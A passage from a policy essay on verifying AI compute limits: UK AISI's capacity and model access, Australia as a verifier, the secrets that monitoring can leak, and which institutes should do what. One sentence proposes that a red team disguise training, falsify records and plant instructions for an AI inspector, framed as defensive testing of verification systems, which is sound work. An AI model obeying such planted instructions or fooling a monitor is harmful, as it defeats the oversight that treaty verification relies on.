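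Losing ten of its roughly 100 people from model testing would matter to UK AISI. In July it was running dangerous hacking tests without live monitoring, so it shouldn't take security engineers away from its own tests to secure other organisations' power meters. But ten more people on compute verification would increase Milton's count of full-time engineers by two-thirds, while ten more testers would make a much smaller difference to model testing. The institute could also use the extra £120 million it received in October to hire hardware engineers, whom it doesn't need for most model tests.

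OpenAI and Anthropic, which endorsed the letter, seem unlikely to retaliate against this work by withholding their models, as long as the institute works only with volunteers at first. Other developers might be less welcoming.

The US government may be the bigger threat to British access. In September UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

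NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal of an American policy. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Nothing suggests that verification caused the dispute. But an administration that opposes limits on AI could object if a British institute became the main developer of tools for enforcing them. UK AISI could reduce this risk by starting with tools that American companies also want, such as proofs of which model is running.

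The dispute is also a reason to work on verification. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute has a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with leading developers. A team of verification experts would still be useful if Britain lost early access to a model, because much of the team's work needs only chips and publicly downloadable models.

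### Australia as a verifier

Australia has no leading AI developer, and a Lowy Institute article argues that this makes it a more credible verifier. A country with its own frontier laboratories might be lenient towards them or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. Australia would have less reason to do either.

The article proposes a government-funded research programme planned jointly by the Australian AI Safety Institute and the country's Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office. Universities, start-ups and data-centre operators could take part. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, so researchers could test power monitoring in operating centres if the owners agreed. They could also install equipment in new centres during construction, which is usually easier than adding it later.

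Australia is an American ally, though, and the article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see it as neutral. A Chinese official might reasonably fear that Australian inspectors would pass secrets to Washington. Australia would fit better as one member of an international body than as the only judge between the two countries. It could also do technical work that doesn't depend on neutrality, such as publishing power-monitoring experiments that anyone can repeat.

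The article's historical example supports a diplomatic role more than a technical one. In 1996, talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled because any single country could block the text. Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it, but the treaty still hasn't entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the US and China, haven't done so.

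Australia's nuclear test monitoring stations are a better technical precedent. Australia hosts 21 facilities in the test-ban treaty's global network, the third most of any country, and they collect data even though the treaty isn't in force. Their location helps a lot, because few other countries could host stations covering the Southern Ocean and the surrounding region, but Australia has no such advantage with data centres.

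### Secrets and surveillance

All three proposals would involve collecting information from places that companies and armies want to keep private. Daley warns that a stronger check usually reveals more. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a facility has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a country could gather computing power for a military project.

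He explains why this is difficult by comparing AI with missiles and biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look closely and may see unrelated commercial secrets. An AI data centre is fairly easy to find, like a silo, because of its size and power use, but its chips can have several uses, like a fermenter, and may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

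Even very limited answers can reveal secrets when combined. One certificate that a laboratory followed the rules reveals almost nothing else, but several years of certificates, compared with power use, job advertisements and satellite images, might reveal when the laboratory starts its biggest projects. AI makes such comparisons easier, and a rival could store the data until it had a better model to analyse it. Daley worries that governments may allow less monitoring because better analysis exposes more secrets as well as catching more cheating. Opponents of the agreement can then say that it doesn't prove enough.

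Daley proposes designing the checks so that the inspected country can confirm what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Nobody knows yet whether this would work against a determined government. An institute could help find out by giving a team the monitor's output and asking it to learn as much as it can about the laboratory. Researchers already measure how much cheating their tools detect, and they should also report what the tools leak. Daley's objection is a good reason to do this research before a treaty, when a leak would come from a test cluster instead of a working laboratory.

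Some people fear that ready-made verification tools would encourage governments to impose limits or spy on citizens. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to this concern about Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, but nobody would need a licence for a laptop. The essay compares these rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those controls create paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and most people never notice the rules. The essay argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because a few large companies make them and an H100 costs about $40,000.

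The comparison works well for registering and counting chips. It works less well for another part of Plan A, which would eventually let either China or the US halt any data centre's chips, because nobody can remotely switch off a pharmacy's whole stock. Monitoring could also spread from chips to people, which would be real surveillance, whatever the reason for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists tracking important AI researchers and monitoring their computers among the capabilities that would help governments slow AI down.

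Governments would also find limits easier to impose if the tools already existed, but they can impose limits without them, as the June export order against Anthropic showed. A government without precise tools may instead use a broad ban on data centres. Fist and colleagues suggest that preparatory policies shouldn't create a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse. Institutes could follow this suggestion by working on tools that check specific facts about chips, and not on remote shutdown or the monitoring of individuals.

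### Which institute should do what?

A large testing institute such as UK AISI should concentrate on trying to break verification systems. Its red team already looks for ways around safeguards, and a similar team could disguise training, falsify records, plant instructions for an AI inspector and search a monitor's output for secrets. Its colleagues at the National Cyber Security Centre understand how states attack computers. It could also give grants and host joint experiments. It has less experience of designing meters or network equipment, so it would do better to pay engineering companies and universities for that. It shouldn't be the only judge of a project it has funded.

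Standards bodies should decide how to measure whether a tool works. One team may now report how often its tool detects training in a five-second recording, while another reports the rate over a day. US CAISI and its parent, NIST, could define common tests, error rates and ways to report leaks, much as the International Network has tried to do for tests of models. They could also maintain recordings of power use for every team to test its software on, and keep others private for the final score. CAISI could start this with a few people and philanthropic money for prizes. With a budget of about $10 million a year, it shouldn't run a pilot data centre.

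A small institute will achieve more by working on one narrow problem. Australia's could arrange for one data-centre operator to install a power meter, then ask Australian weapons-inspection experts to run a mock inspection of the building. Canada's could ask the National Research Council to study one component, such as a tamper-proof sensor. An institute with almost no money could send an observer to someone else's experiment, so that its government would have at least one person who can explain the results if negotiations begin.
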